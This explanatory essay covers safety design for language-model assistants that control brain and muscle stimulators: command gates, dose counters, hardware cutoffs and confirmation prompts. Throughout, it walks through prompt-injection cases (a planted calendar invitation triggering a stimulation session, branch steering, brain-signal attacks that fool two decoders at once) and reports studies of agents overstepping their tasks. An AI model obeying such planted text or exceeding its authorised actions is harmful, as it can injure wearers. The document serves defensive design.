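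A list of pairs also avoids the weakness of separate limits on current and pulse length, because it leaves out dangerous combinations. The study is evidence that a controller can be useful with so few choices, but only one person took part, the controller was not a language model, and nobody tried to attack it.

The list restricted each choice but not the sequence of choices, so the controller could have stayed at the top level for an entire three-minute task. It worked in steps of a tenth of a second, or 1,800 steps per task. A language model needs larger units to choose from. If each item on the list is a complete session with its own start, ramp and end, one choice covers 20 minutes and the maker can test exactly what the wearer will feel.

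A short list also prevents some accidental mistakes, such as the swapped numbers in `set_current(20, 2)`. A wrong program number either selects another tested session or is one that the headband doesn't recognise.

### AuthGuard-R's two gates

A tested command can still be wrong. *AuthGuard-R* gives the example of a hospital robot taking medicine to Station 101. A printed notice says that the station has closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. The robot can reach Station 103 without hitting anyone, so a program that checks only for physical safety would allow the trip.

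The system therefore has two gates, and an action must pass both before it runs. One checks physical safety. The other compares the action with a mission that the operator has confirmed and cryptographically signed. The mission lists the robot, the permitted actions and objects, the places, the numerical limits and an expiry time. Changing any of these requires a new signature.

Provenance labels support the second gate by recording the source of each part of a proposed action. An authenticated operator can change the destination, but text from a camera, a retrieved document or nearby speech can only inform the model's plan. The labels do not show whether a statement is true. The notice about Station 101 cannot redirect the medicine even if it is genuine.

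The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, with 120 attacks each. Haiku proposed an unauthorised action in 23 trials and Qwen in 86, and the gate rejected all 109.

A fixed comparison with a correctly written mission should always give this result, so the result mainly shows that the missions and the code were correct for these attacks. One early mission didn't specify that the robot could return to base only when its battery was low, so the gate accepted an unjustified return until the researchers added the condition. In a separate test with hand-written actions, the two gates blocked all 11 attacks and allowed all seven legitimate actions, but seven is too few to show how often the system would block legitimate actions in use. The researchers have not yet tested the system on a robot or in a simulator.

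The headband could use a much smaller mission that allows only one start of program 2, on this headband, before 3 p.m. A second session would then need a new confirmation, which would also stop an assistant from starting extra sessions even when there is no attack. *AuthGuard-R* rejects ordinary actions when something is wrong with the mission or the gate, but allows a few emergency actions, such as stopping, that the operator authorised in advance. The headband's stop command should likewise work when everything else has failed.

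### The headband redesigned

The new headband accepts two commands, `start_program(id)` and `stop`. It stores three programs, each with a gradual rise and fall in current: program 1 delivers 1 mA for 10 minutes, program 2 delivers 1 mA for 20 minutes, and program 3 delivers 2 mA for 20 minutes. The device also enforces the maker's limits on total dose at a level below the programs.

The headband also stores the wearer's prescription, which lists the programs she may use (1 and 2) and marks 2 as her usual one. Only a separate settings tool with its own key can change the prescription. The assistant can read it but has no command for editing it, so text in a message cannot add program 3.

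The software has two parts, a reader and a planner. The reader processes the calendar, messages and web pages, and none of its notes are passed on. The planner receives the wearer's request and the list of programs, but no outside text. Apart from summaries, which go straight to the screen, the reader can return only a time or an item from a fixed list. A command gate between the planner and the headband checks that the program is on the prescription and that the choice came from the wearer's request or the prescription.

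The stranger's March invitation contained the false claim that the wearer always uses the full 2 mA. Suppose its title also included an instruction for the assistant to start a session the next time she says thank you.

| What happens | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| She asks about her afternoon | The title enters the context of the model that can call `set_current` | The title goes to the reader, which has no device commands |
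| The model follows the planted text | It saves the claim as her preference and waits for her thanks | The reader may write a misleading summary, which appears on her screen but never reaches the planner |
| She says thank you | The model outputs `set_current(2, 20)` and the session starts | The planner sees only her thanks and does nothing |
| In May she asks for her usual session | The model loads the false preference and again chooses 2 mA | The planner finds program 2 in the prescription |
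| The model asks for the strongest setting anyway | The headband accepts it, since 2 mA is within its limit | The command gate refuses program 3 |

The new design works even if the invitation completely fools the reader, or if the maker replaces the reader with a cheaper model that follows every instruction it reads.

A faulty planner could still call `start_program(2)` six times in an afternoon, so the assistant should only suggest sessions rather than start them until the headband itself tracks the dose and detects poor contact.

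### What a calendar entry can still change

The wearer may still want a session timed by her calendar. She might ask for her usual program to start 20 minutes before her next meeting. The planner then queries the reader for the meeting's start time, and the reader returns it. A stranger who invites her to a meeting at 5:30, when she will be driving home, can make the session start at 5:10. The command gate allows it because the program is on her prescription, the request is genuine and the time is valid.

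The maker could have the gate reject any time that comes from the calendar, which would be safest but would remove the feature. As a compromise, the app could look up the meeting once, show her the start time straight away and keep that time even if the calendar changes. If the app looks up the meeting again later, an invitation that arrives after she has approved the session can change when the session starts. She could also set hours when no session may start.

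Content can similarly influence which program is chosen. If she asks for whichever of her programs the clinic's message recommends, the reader has to pick 1 or 2, and a forged message can make it pick the longer one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The content can affect which of the plan's existing paths is taken, but cannot add a new one. This is tolerable for the headband as long as every program on the list would be safe to receive by mistake. A muscle stimulator can't meet that condition, because even its tested movements can injure.

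Outside content can also prevent a session. A planted notice that the clinic has cancelled today's treatment might lead the planner to skip it. Skipping a session does no harm with the headband, but outside content should not affect whether a patient who depends on stimulation receives it.

Finally, the reader's summary can mislead the wearer. If it includes a claim that her clinic now recommends 20 minutes instead of 10, she may request program 2 herself, and every label will correctly show that the request came from her. The app can reduce this risk by displaying summaries of outside text in a different style from the headband's own messages, with the sender's name beside each claim.

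## Limits and stops enforced by the device itself

Isolation can't stop a faulty planner from repeating a session or a forged meeting from setting a session's start time. The headband's own limits apply to every session, and most of these limits belong in the command gate.

### Where the command gate has to run

The gate should run in the headband's firmware, because every command has to pass through the firmware to reach the electrodes. Putting the gate in the phone app, next to the model, would be easier, but it would then check only the commands that pass through the app. Another device that pairs with the headband would bypass it, and a security flaw in the phone could disable it.

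The model and the phone must also be unable to rewrite the firmware or the limits stored in it. *A clinical grade neurostimulation implant for hierarchical control of physiological activity* (Benjaber, Zamora and colleagues, 2025) describes new firmware for a brain implant that existing patients can receive wirelessly, without more surgery. This benefits patients, but it also means a limit in the firmware is only as secure as the update process. The headband's maker could sign each update with a key that never leaves the factory, and make the headband accept updates only while the wearer holds down a button on it.

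A limit built into a circuit is even harder to change. If a 20 V supply feeds the electrodes through a 10,000-ohm resistor, the current can never exceed 20 / 10,000 = 0.002 A, or 2 mA, whatever the firmware does. The wearer's skin adds resistance and lowers the current, so a real product would probably use a more precise current-limiting circuit. The headband also needs limits in firmware, because these circuits can't count the wearer's sessions.

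### Six checks, in order

The current starts only after a command has passed every check that applies to it. The order of the checks matters because some depend on earlier ones. For example, the gate can't compare the requested current with a limit until it has found a valid number in the message.

1. Valid command. The message must be complete, come from an authorised device and contain a command that exists. *A Biomimetic, SoC-Based Neural Stimulator for Novel Arbitrary-Waveform Stimulation Protocols* describes a stimulator that uses a checksum, a number calculated from the message, to detect corrupted commands. It discards them, so the result is a missing pulse and not an oversized one. A checksum catches only accidental damage, because an attacker can calculate a correct one.

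2. Value. The current and duration must be within their limits, which catches the swapped numbers in `set_current(20, 2)`. A device with many electrodes also needs a limit on the total. *Fuzzing the brain*, which searches automatically for commands that break such limits, separates violations at one electrode from violations by the whole pattern.

3. Rate of change. The current must rise and fall gradually, which catches a sudden jump to a permitted value. The Percept brain stimulator has such a ramp, but the clinicians in *Neural signal data collection and analysis of Percept™ PC BrainSense recordings* often switched it off while testing settings, to save time and reduce electrical noise. Only a clinician's tool should be able to do that.

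4. Device state. The electrodes must be in good contact and no other session may be running. The Percept's electrodes undergo an impedance test (a measure of how strongly they resist current) each time the clinician's tablet connects. The headband has to repeat the test throughout a session, because a sponge that was wet at the start may dry out.

5. Accumulated dose. The new session must not take the total charge over the cap. This catches a series of sessions that would each be acceptable alone.

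6. Time since last contact. The headband must have heard from the app recently, or it ends the session. This catches a lost connection, which would otherwise leave the current running with no way to stop it from the phone.

Besides checking the commanded value, the device needs to check its actual output, in case a fault makes it deliver more than the command specified. *Wireless Electrical Stimulators and Sensors Network for Closed Loop Control in Rehabilitation* describes stimulators that each measure the current they deliver and limit it locally, so the protection works even when the wireless link fails.

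The check on contact uses a watchdog, a timer that acts when expected messages stop arriving. *PQ-Neurolink*, a design for secure communication with brain-computer interfaces, enters a safe state immediately if a message fails authentication or is a replay of an old one. If messages are late, it enters the safe state only after three important updates in a row are missing or out of date. At its update rate, this takes 60 to 120 milliseconds, plus the time to shut down. The headband can wait longer, since a few more seconds of current do no harm. Its app could send a signal every second, and the headband could start reducing the current after three missed signals. The signal only shows that the app is running, so it may continue while the wearer is asleep.

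The device should record each command it refuses and the first check that command failed. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that recommend actions in industrial plants, uses a separate evaluator to report the same information about each failed proposal. If a headband suddenly starts refusing commands at the dose check, the maker should investigate why the assistant keeps trying to start sessions.

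### The headband's dose counter

Suppose the headband allows 2.4 coulombs in any 24 hours, the charge of one session at full current and a third of the 7.2 C that the safety review treated as conventional. The wearer has already received 1.2 C today. To show the arithmetic, suppose also that the headband still accepts `set_current`, and a request arrives for 1.5 mA over 20 minutes:

1.5 mA × 1,200 s = 1.8 C

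1.2 C + 1.8 C = 3.0 C

The gate refuses the session because 3.0 C is over the cap, even though the current and the duration are each within their limits. It is better to refuse and show the wearer how much of the day's dose is left than to shorten the session to 13 minutes and 20 seconds. The shorter session would use exactly the remaining 1.2 C, but nobody would have chosen or tested it.

The redesigned headband accepts only stored programs, and the same counter works with them. Program 2 delivers at most 1.2 C (1 mA for 20 minutes), so if a planner calls `start_program(2)` six times, the headband runs two sessions and rejects the other four calls.

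The counter can't replace the check on values. The swapped command `set_current(20, 2)` would deliver 20 mA for 120 seconds, which is also 2.4 C. If the wearer had received nothing that day, the counter alone would allow ten times the permitted current.

Small design choices can make the counter useless:

- If the total disappears when the headband loses power, turning it off and on again gives the wearer a fresh allowance. The total has to be in memory that survives a restart.
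- If the headband takes the date from the phone, a faulty app can move it forward by a day. The headband needs its own timer.
- If the count resets at midnight, the wearer can receive 2.4 C just before midnight and another 2.4 C just after, or 4.8 C in 40 minutes. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this.
- If the headband adds charge to the total only when a session ends, a crash during the session can lose the record. It should reserve the full charge at the start and return the unused part if she stops early.

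The counter also tracks use per headband rather than per wearer. Its count does not include a wearer's sessions on a second headband, and two people who share a headband share its allowance.

An unwanted morning session could use up the dose the wearer wanted for the evening. This is acceptable for the headband because missing a session does no harm. Once tests show that the counter and the contact check work, the headband will meet the earlier condition for letting the assistant start programs 1 and 2 instead of only suggesting them.

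### A simple controller behind a complex one

Refusing a command is enough when the device can safely do nothing. When it can't, as with an aircraft in a dive, something else has to take over the controls. A standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

Simplex has three parts. A complex controller normally runs the system. It performs well, but nobody can fully verify it. A safety controller does much less and is simple enough to verify. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the safety controller while there is still time to prevent harm. Because safety depends only on the two simple parts, the complex controller can contain mistakes or even malware. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an automatic system that prevents aircraft from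 hitting the ground. Its safety controller performs only a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

The decision module has to switch early enough for the safety controller to finish its work. Suppose the headband's safety controller brings the current down to zero over 30 seconds, and that a fault keeps a 2 mA session running past its end. During the ramp the average current is 1 mA, so the ramp itself delivers:

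½ × 2 mA × 30 s = 0.03 C

To stay within the 2.4 C cap, the safety controller therefore has to take over when the total reaches 2.37 C.

Simplex suits language models because it doesn't require anyone to understand the complex controller. According to *ADMITBench*, a version called Black-Box Simplex works even when the controller's internals are unavailable, as they are when the device maker rents a model from another company. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the last safeguard for physical systems that use foundation models, because realistic systems can't yet be fully verified. *GURU* (2026) applies the same design to groups of AI agents, with a rules engine as the decision module.

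Early versions ran all three parts as programs on one computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and decision module run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can remove it. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) note that even a formally verified program is exposed to faults in the operating system and processor beneath it. They divided the work between hardware and software, putting the safety controller and decision module on a separate chip.

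In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) used this arrangement to defend against attacks like Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged industrial motors. The motors normally ran at 807 to 1,210 Hz, but in one case Stuxnet set a motor to 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,604 Hz, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Mohan and colleagues built a prototype that balanced an inverted pendulum, with the safety parts on a trusted chip. They argue that the pendulum stays safe even if an attacker gains full control of the main computer.

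A compromised phone app could also show "session ended" while current was still flowing. The headband should therefore have a light that depends directly on the measured current.

The guarantee in *S3A* assumes that engineers never update the system remotely, which is not true of an implant with wireless upgrades. A second chip also adds little protection if it runs a copy of the same code. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about several systems failing together is a software fault shared by identical copies. The usual defence is to build the backup differently, so for the headband, a current-limiting circuit is a better backup to the gate than a second copy of it.

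### Joint limits for generated movements

In *Generative Muscle Stimulation*, Ho, Nith and colleagues (2026) put a rule-based program between a language model and a person's muscles. The system helps the wearer use unfamiliar objects. For example, a wearer facing a foreign window says "EMS, help me open this window". The system then collects a picture from her smart glasses, her location, and her body's position from sensors in a suit.

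OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then describes how to do the task, turns the description into movements, and matches each movement to a list of stimulations that the suit can produce. The rule-based program, which contains no language model, compares the result with a table of joint limits and with the wearer's current pose. It stops any movement that no body can make, such as turning the neck by 180 degrees, and any movement that the joint has no room left to make.

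The program also changes some commands. If a joint can make only part of a movement, the next joint towards the torso makes the rest. In one example, the model's command was to turn the wrist by 45 degrees, and the program split this into 14 degrees at the wrist and 31 at the elbow. This makes the system more useful, but it moves the wearer's elbow when the command was only for her wrist. The headband's gate is safer in this respect because it can only allow or block a command.

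Before stimulation starts, the system reads out which muscles it will move and waits for the wearer to confirm. Once it starts, another set of rules compares the joint's actual movement with the expected one:

- If the joint moves as expected, stimulation continues.
- If it does not move for three seconds, stimulation halts.
- If it moves the opposite way, the system assumes that the wearer is resisting and stops. A collision can have the same effect.

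Three seconds is reasonable for a jar that won't open, but a long time for a hand pressed against a hot pan. These rules also can't detect danger in a movement that goes as planned, such as bending the elbow of someone holding a blade.

### Twelve tasks without parts of the system

To measure what each part contributed, Ho and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and compared the generated commands with sequences that three of the researchers had written by hand. The 12 tasks included opening a pill bottle, cutting vegetables and releasing a shoe from a bicycle pedal. The error score was the lowest total penalty for turning the generated sequence into the handwritten one. A missing step added 6 points and an extra step added 1. Using the wrong joint, using the wrong side of the body and exceeding a joint's limit each added 2.

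| Version | Mean weighted error | Mean unweighted error |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 15.4 | 10 |
| Without the wearer's pose | 24.6 | 11 |
| Without context, such as the picture and location | 28.4 | 12 |
| Without body knowledge, such as joint limits | 30.8 | 13 |
| Plain model | 45.6 | 19 |

The plain model still had the list of valid movements, so its poor score is not just a matter of format.

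Adding body knowledge halves the weighted error, from 30.8 to 15.4, but lowers the unweighted error only from 13 to 10, so the size of the benefit depends on the weights. A missing step also counts three times as much as a joint bent backward, so the score measures whether a movement would work more than whether it would injure someone. The more useful result for safety is that only the two versions without joint limits generated movements that exceeded those limits. The rules should prevent such movements if the table of limits is right and the sensors measure the pose correctly.

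The full system never matched the handwritten sequences exactly. It took 23.6 seconds on average to generate a set of commands, compared with 7.2 seconds for the plain model, because it called the model three times. The picture the model used is therefore usually more than 20 seconds old when stimulation starts, and the wearer may have picked something up since then. The delay also means that a stop can't depend on a new answer from the model.

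### Twelve people and deliberate mistakes

Ho and colleagues then tested how people react when the system is wrong. Twelve participants, with an average age of 25, each did six tasks while thinking aloud. The stimulation was correct from the start in the window task. In the other five, the first commands contained a deliberate error, such as shaking the hand that wasn't holding the spray can or turning the neck instead of the hand. If participants said "EMS, think again", they received a correct version.

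Participants succeeded in 92% of the 72 trials and in 90% of the trials that began with an error. In 28% of the trials with errors, they worked out the task without asking for a new version. One participant said that the body's intuitions "help notice errors right away".

In the camera task, the researchers had added meaningless elbow movements, but one participant decided they were meant to bring the viewfinder to the eye, and another thought they might be for checking something. A person who expects help may find a reason for a wrong movement, so the wearer is an unreliable check on what the model does.

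The study also didn't test the live system. The researchers generated all the commands in advance, and an experimenter triggered them when a participant spoke. Participants took fixed starting positions and did not hear the spoken summary that normally precedes stimulation. The laboratory tasks were simple, and errors did little more than waste participants' time. The results are reasonable evidence that people can recover from harmless mistakes when they have time to think, but very weak evidence that someone could stop a dangerous movement, which may be over before she can say "EMS, stop".

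In the University of Chicago's report on the system, Pedro Lopes, who supervised the work, calls it "just the first step" and compares it to a superhero suit for the laboratory. He does not claim that it is ready for daily use.

### Hostile content in the muscle-stimulation study

The paper's safety measures are meant to handle mistakes by the model and discomfort from the stimulation, and the paper doesn't consider hostile content. But other people's text and speech can reach the model through the camera and microphone, as in Human Operator. The wearer can also save personal settings by voice. The system adds these settings to the model's prompt in later sessions, so a false one could persist.

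The joint rules would still work against an attacker, because they apply regardless of why the model commands a movement. If a sign caused the model to command a 180-degree turn of the wearer's neck, the rules would block it. They wouldn't block an attack that made the model bend her elbow while she held boiling water, because they don't account for what is in her hand. She might still refuse the movement when the system read out the muscles it was about to move.

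The joint rules appear to run in the software that controls the suit, not in the suit itself. The suit's programming interface accepts the strength, frequency and duration of each stimulation, so another program with access to the interface could send commands that bypass the rules.

### A separate process and a power switch

The voice controls in *Generative Muscle Stimulation* run in a separate process, so the wearer can still say "EMS, stop" if the part that generates movements freezes. This is better than having one program do both jobs, but both processes depend on the same operating system, and the stop command has to pass through software to reach the stimulator. The command may not arrive if the computer crashes or the connection drops, and the microphone may not pick it up in a noisy room.

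Opening a switch in the wire between the current source and the electrode stops the current, even if every program in the system is still sending commands to stimulate. The switch should need power to stay closed, so that a flat battery or a broken control wire opens it.

The wearer also has to be able to use the switch while the device is acting on her. She can't press a button on her left wrist if the stimulator is holding her right arm straight. If she has to squeeze a switch to keep the device running, stimulation can clench her hand around it, so the switch should also open when she squeezes hard. Someone wearing a headband can more simply pull it off. The sudden end of the current may sting, so the normal stop command should ramp the current down, leaving the switch for emergencies.

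The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s, is the best-known case of software replacing hardware protection. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented the beam from running in an unsafe setup. The Therac-25 relied mainly on software for this. In six known cases between 1985 and 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. The Therac-20's software had one of the same errors, but its interlocks kept that error from harming anyone. The headband's maker could repeat this mistake by removing the current-limiting circuit to save money after the firmware had run for a year without a fault.

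### When "off" is the wrong state

Cutting the power is safe for the headband but not for every implant, because some patients' symptoms return severely when stimulation stops. A device's safe state is the condition it enters after a fault or stop command, and for these patients it has to include treatment.

*DyNeuMo Mk-2* (Toth, Zamora and colleagues, 2020) describes a research implant designed this way. It adjusts brain stimulation according to the time of day and signals from its sensors. The clinician sets limits on these adjustments, decides how fast stimulation ramps between programs, and chooses a fallback program. If the automatic adjustments cause trouble, the patient can press a button on a handheld controller to make the implant stop responding to its sensors and run the fallback program. The patient's commands take priority over all automatic control, and the patient can also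 turn stimulation off completely.

Toth and colleagues tested the implant on a bench, so their results don't show how patients fare on a fallback program. Benjaber and colleagues, writing about the implant's successor, report that one patient in an earlier trial accidentally received daytime stimulation throughout the night, which disturbed the patient's sleep and made the daytime symptoms worse. A fallback program that suits the day may therefore be acceptable for a few hours but not for a month, and the device should alert someone when the program has been running for a long time.

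*PQ-Neurolink* recommends that stimulators switch off when they lose contact and stay off until the connection returns. That is right for the headband and for a stimulator used in rehabilitation exercises. It would be dangerous for a patient who depends on continuous stimulation, because a flat phone battery could end the treatment. That patient's implant should keep running the clinician's program and refuse new commands until the connection is secure again.

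| Device | Suitable safe state |
|---|---|
| Headband | Ramp down to zero, with a switch that cuts the current at once |
| Muscle stimulator | Stop all stimulation immediately |
| Robot arm carrying a load | Stop moving and hold the load |
| Insulin pump for a patient who needs constant insulin | Continue the background rate and refuse extra doses |
| Brain stimulator for a patient who depends on it | Continue on the clinician's fallback program |

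The right state can also depend on the fault. If an insulin pump's valve is stuck open, stopping the pump is better, whatever the patient's usual needs. The maker has to choose a response to each fault in the worst-case analysis, working with the patient's doctor if the device is an implant.

Computers outside the body can already change the settings of research implants. *Epilepsy Personal Assistant Device* describes a system that analyses brain signals on an external device and changes the implant's stimulation through the manufacturer's programming interface, using approaches that a physician has defined as safe. A developer could connect a language model to the same interface. The physician's limits would then be the only barrier to a harmful command, and they are meant to guard against errors by a program that responds to brain signals, not against commands influenced by a stranger's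 text.

An attacker who can't send a harmful command may still be able to trigger the safe state, for example by jamming the wireless link or sending messages that fail authentication. The headband's user then misses a session, while the implant runs its fallback program for hours or days, so the clinician has to choose that program as carefully as the main treatment.

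## Confirming that the wearer meant it

The wearer may not want a session even if it passes all six of the headband's checks. The forged 5:30 meeting, for example, would start a permitted session at 5:10, while she is driving home. The headband can't detect whether she wants the session, so it has to prompt her to confirm it.

### What a confirmation has to establish

A confirmation should establish that the wearer wants this action now. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) defines intent by what the user stated in trusted input, because software can't observe a state of mind. By that standard, a button press shows only that someone pressed the button after receiving a particular message. How well it shows the wearer's intent depends on who wrote the message and who or what else could have responded.

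The model must not write the confirmation message. If planted text has misled the assistant, it might describe program 3 as "your usual gentle session", and the wearer would approve it without knowing what it was. Ordinary software should build the message from the command itself. The headband could store a short recording for each program, such as "Program 2, one milliamp, twenty minutes, starting now", and play the one that matches the command waiting in its firmware, so that a compromised phone can't change the words either.

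The model must also be unable to answer the confirmation request itself. Some assistants can operate a phone's screen, so they could tap a "Yes" button in the app, but they can't press a physical button on the headband that connects directly to its firmware. A spoken "yes" is weaker confirmation than a button press, because the microphone also picks up loudspeakers and other people.

Each press should approve one command and expire after about 15 seconds. If the program changes after the wearer has pressed, the headband has to require another press. Her approval also can't override the device's limits, so it can't authorise 20 mA or a session over the dose cap.

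A button doesn't identify the person who presses it. The contact check shows that somebody is wearing the headband, but that could be the owner's child. A fingerprint reader would probably be excessive for a device with a low daily cap, but reasonable for a stimulator whose permitted settings can do harm.

### How often people approve the wrong action

Much of the evidence on approvals comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming assistant approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the assistant proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands.

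Anthropic also ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of effect approval fatigue. The company published the study to support its own automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The refusal rate for a headband that asks twice a day should be closer to the early 17%, which is still low.

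Some people stop reading requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The headband should therefore rarely ask for confirmation and have no "don't ask again" setting.

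Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones (96 of 238). Of these 34 participants, 30 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. Wearers would probably treat an extra headband session more like the phone call, since it would also seem helpful.

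Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about (66.8%). The two approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because participants weren't asked about actions they had set to "never" or "allow". Still, an "ask" rule leaves the decision until the action comes up, whereas the headband's prescription settles it in advance.

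Repeated requests make matters worse. If a wearer had a 40.3% chance of approving each unwanted session, independently of the others, the chance that she would approve at least one of five is:

1 − 0.597⁵ ≈ 0.92, or 92%

The headband therefore needs a limit on how often the assistant can ask.

### What a better message changes

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is allowed, but planted text has led the agent to fill the file with raw invoice rows.

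They gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens, and each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
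| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of reorganising them is less certain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference between the last two screens ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

On the headband, the missing fact is usually which sessions the wearer has already had. If she has had program 2 once today, the message could continue: "This is your second session today and uses the rest of your daily limit." The firmware generates that sentence from its dose counter, so planted text can't alter it.

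Even the best screen let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Confirmation can reduce unwanted sessions, but a maker can't rely on it to stop a command that would injure the wearer.

### Wearers who cannot press a button or speak

A wearer who can't press a button can confirm with an eye or breath switch. For the few people who have no movement reliable enough for a switch, confirmation may have to come from brain activity.

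In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Krasa and colleagues decoded sentences that three people with electrodes implanted in the motor cortex imagined saying. The decoder got 14% to 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 26% to 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Those error rates are too high for a wearer to approve a dose in free speech. Detecting a single imagined keyword was much more accurate, and the researchers used one to lock and unlock the decoder.

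The wearer should choose an unusual keyword phrase that the device never shows or speaks. Kunz and colleagues could also decode some inner speech that they had not asked for, such as numbers while participants counted shapes, so a wearer might think "yes" without meaning to answer the device. Words that participants heard or read also produced neural patterns similar to those for words they imagined saying. For one participant, the researchers could identify which of seven words the person was hearing with 92.1% accuracy. A prompt that displays the keyword, or a stranger who says it aloud, might therefore help to cause a false detection.

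*Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* proposes detecting whether the user intends to speak before decoding any words, and cites a study that detected speech with 92% accuracy. The kind of occasional false start that is a nuisance in a speech aid could deliver an unintended dose in a stimulator.

### Brain-Prompt Injection

Software can also treat a decoded brain signal as permission for a language-model agent to act. Tai (2026), in *Brain-Prompt Injection*, sorts attacks on such systems into four classes:

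| Class | What the attacker does | Role in the study |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Alters the brain signal to mislead one decoder | Supporting test |
| C2 | Alters only the text that the agent reads | Main test |
| C3 | Alters the brain signal to mislead two decoders together | Main test |
| C4 | Sends repeated queries to learn how the system responds | Listed for logging, not tested |

A monitor that receives only brain signals can't notice a C2 attack. Suppose the wearer imagines moving her left hand to answer "yes" to a question about her lights, and planted text makes the agent treat the answer as approval for a session. Her brain signal is genuine and the decoder has read it correctly. In Tai's notation the action depends on the decoded command *y* and the context *m*, and the attacker has changed only *m*. The monitor's input is the same as it would be without an attack, so:

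P(alarm during a C2 attack) − P(alarm without one) = 0

A more sensitive monitor would have the same problem. The system needs a provenance label on the text.

To guard against altered brain signals, a designer might require two different decoders to agree. This helps with ordinary mistakes if the decoders tend to make different ones. But both receive the same signal, so an attacker can look for one alteration that misleads both. Tai writes the risk as a product:

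P(wrong action) = P(first decoder misled) × P(second misled, given that the first is) × P(system acts without further confirmation)

Neither tests on ordinary recordings nor separate attack tests on each decoder reveal the middle term. If an attack misleads each decoder 60% of the time, it might mislead both at once anywhere from 20% to 60% of the time.

### Results on recorded brain signals

Tai used 5,400 events from a public collection of EEG recordings. In each event, one of 60 people moved, or imagined moving, their left or right fist. Software decoded which fist it was and selected "cursor left" or "cursor right". These commands were harmless stand-ins that only recorded the choice. The two decoders were right about 78% and 79% of the time and disagreed on 17.4% of events. For the C3 attacks, the attacker knew how both decoders worked and could change the signal by about 8% of its standard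 deviation. Tai repeated the experiment with ten separately trained sets of decoders.

| Attack | Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | No provenance check | 1.000 |
| C2 | Provenance check | 0.000 |
| C3 | Decoder agreement and provenance | 1.000 |
| C3 | Ideal confirmation and provenance | 0.000 |
| C3 | Second EEG recording, 5% false-acceptance target | 0.178 |
| C3 | Second EEG recording, 1% false-acceptance target | 0.091 |

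A fixed program chose the action, either obeying untrusted text or blocking it according to its label, so the two C2 results follow from the rules of the test. They show that a correct label is enough to block the attack, but not how often a real model would follow the text. Tai later found the same pattern in a similar test with Claude Opus 4.7 choosing among harmless actions, but that model was also given a fixed policy in its prompt.

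The C3 result with agreement is more informative. Weak decoders don't explain it, because in a related test Tai selected 800 cases that both decoders had read correctly before the attack, and the attack succeeded in all 800.

The 0.000 for ideal confirmation is a best case that no product could achieve, because the program had access to the correct answer. The last two rows replace that answer with a second, unaltered EEG recording, which a third decoder reads. Successful attacks fell from 100% to 17.8% and 9.1% in those rows, but only 57.3% and 45.8% of genuine commands went through.

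### The cost of a strict confirmation

Tai then trained the third decoder and set its threshold on separate recordings. Using the same recordings for both makes the threshold too lenient.

The method starts with recordings in which the person did not intend a given command. The decoder scores how strongly each recording resembles that command, and Tai sets the threshold so that few reach it. With 99 recordings and a target of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest score. A new recording of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of reaching it.

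Two measures describe the result. The false-acceptance rate is the share of attacked cases in which the decoder confirms a command the person did not intend. Clean utility is the share of genuine commands that the decoder confirms when there is no attack.

| Target | False-acceptance rate | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| 1% | 0.004 | 0.150 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.335 |
| 10% | 0.119 | 0.452 |

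The paper's abstract reports a clean utility of 0.150 at a false-acceptance rate of 0.000, but the detailed results give a clean utility of 0.060, which means the system would reject 94 of every 100 genuine commands. A better decoder raised clean utility to 0.104, with a false-acceptance rate of 0.003.

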